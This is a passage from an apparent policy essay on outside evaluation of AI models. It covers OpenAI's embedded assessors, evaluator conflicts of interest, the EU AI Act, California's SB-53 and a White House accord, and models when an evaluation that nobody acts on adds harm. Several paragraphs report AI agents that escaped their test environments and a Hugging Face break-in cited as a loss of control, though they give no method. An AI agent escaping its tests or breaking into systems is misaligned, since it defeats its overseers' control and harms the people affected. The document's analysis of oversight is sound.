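| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

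Transluce's terms are better than METR's were in June. Transluce has editorial control, accepts no payment beyond computing and equipment, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions and decides on further access. Transluce describes its six weeks of access as not comparable to an employee's.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, which could show whether managers ignored concerns that staff had raised. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it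 expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo's four months and Transluce's planned second assessment in 2027 partly support that reply, but outsiders cannot yet judge the work because the assessments have barely begun.

Employees also have to feel able to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed that the dismissals would discourage such contact, but employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may still say less in an interview.

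Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has a financial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though Faculty may still do excellent work. In an open letter, evaluators argue against significant commercial ties of this kind. Evaluators could avoid this conflict of interest if AI companies paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the work.

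### What the rules demand

A law can give evaluators access that does not depend on a company's goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

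Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the EU's AI Act requires providers of very capable models to have external experts test their models and to monitor the models after release. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. A vague framework is therefore a concern for the regulator as well as for readers.

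The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty. In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped their tests. That month, Virkkunen described an investigation only as a possible next step.

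Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official argues in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts disagree, the Commission's powers would not cover some of the clearest recent examples of AI agents causing harm.

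California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The penalty could encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a company that promises only to "consider" a pause can hardly break its promise. Audits under Illinois's SB 315 are not due to begin until 2028.

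The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House accord pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support this commitment.

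| Rule or promise | Layers it reaches | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capability, through external testing; monitoring may reach human interaction | The Commission can demand safeguards, restrict or recall the model, or fine the company |
| California's SB-53 | Those the company's framework covers, mainly capability | A fine, if the company breaks its own framework |
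| White House accord | Mainly capability, with a review of safety practices | Whatever the company chooses to do |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Capability, and use by OpenAI's own staff | Published reports; Transluce's full findings also go to a board committee |

None of these clearly requires a trial with ordinary users, such as the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots, or a study of effects on society. Reuel and colleagues expect sector-specific rules to cover some applications, but for general-purpose systems the new duties mostly strengthen evaluation at the layer evaluators already covered best in 2023.

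### Evaluation without consequences

Weidinger and colleagues say that an evaluation must have "real consequences", meaning its results must reach decision-makers in time to affect a decision. A sceptic could go further and argue that an evaluation nobody acts on is worse than none, because the public trusts a product more after hearing that experts have examined it.

A simple calculation shows when this would be true. Let s be the share of dangerous products that the evaluation detects, a the chance that someone then stops the release, and u the increase in use that comes from public reassurance. Compared with having no evaluation, the expected harm is multiplied by

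(1 − s × a) × (1 + u).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluation detects 80% of dangerous products, a bad result stops the release one time in ten, and reassurance raises use by 20%. The harm is then multiplied by 0.92 × 1.2 = 1.10, so the evaluation has increased it by about 10%. If a bad result stops the release half the time, the multiplier falls to 0.72. The break-even point is about one time in five. A better test can't make up for a company that ignores the results, because detecting dangerous products reduces harm only if bad results sometimes stop their release.

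Defenders of evaluation can reply that others besides the company can act. Stelling and colleagues argue that published assessments inform regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build on a model. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

Recent events partly support this reply. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some of the escaped agents from the press, and it then questioned the companies. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But publicity does not always raise standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification.

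OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that will receive Transluce's full findings, can delay a release. According to testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee has formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. This is good evidence that a body inside a company can act on safety concerns. But the group notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee asked for these delays, and Transluce cannot publish what it finds in internal-only models. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge whether the committee should have acted more often.

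As with safety cases, the accusation of false assurance is weaker if the company publishes the details, and weaker still if it set a limit beforehand. If the Irish company announced before launch that it would withdraw the assistant after 100 missed emergencies, a health ministry, an insurer or a journalist could hold it to that number.
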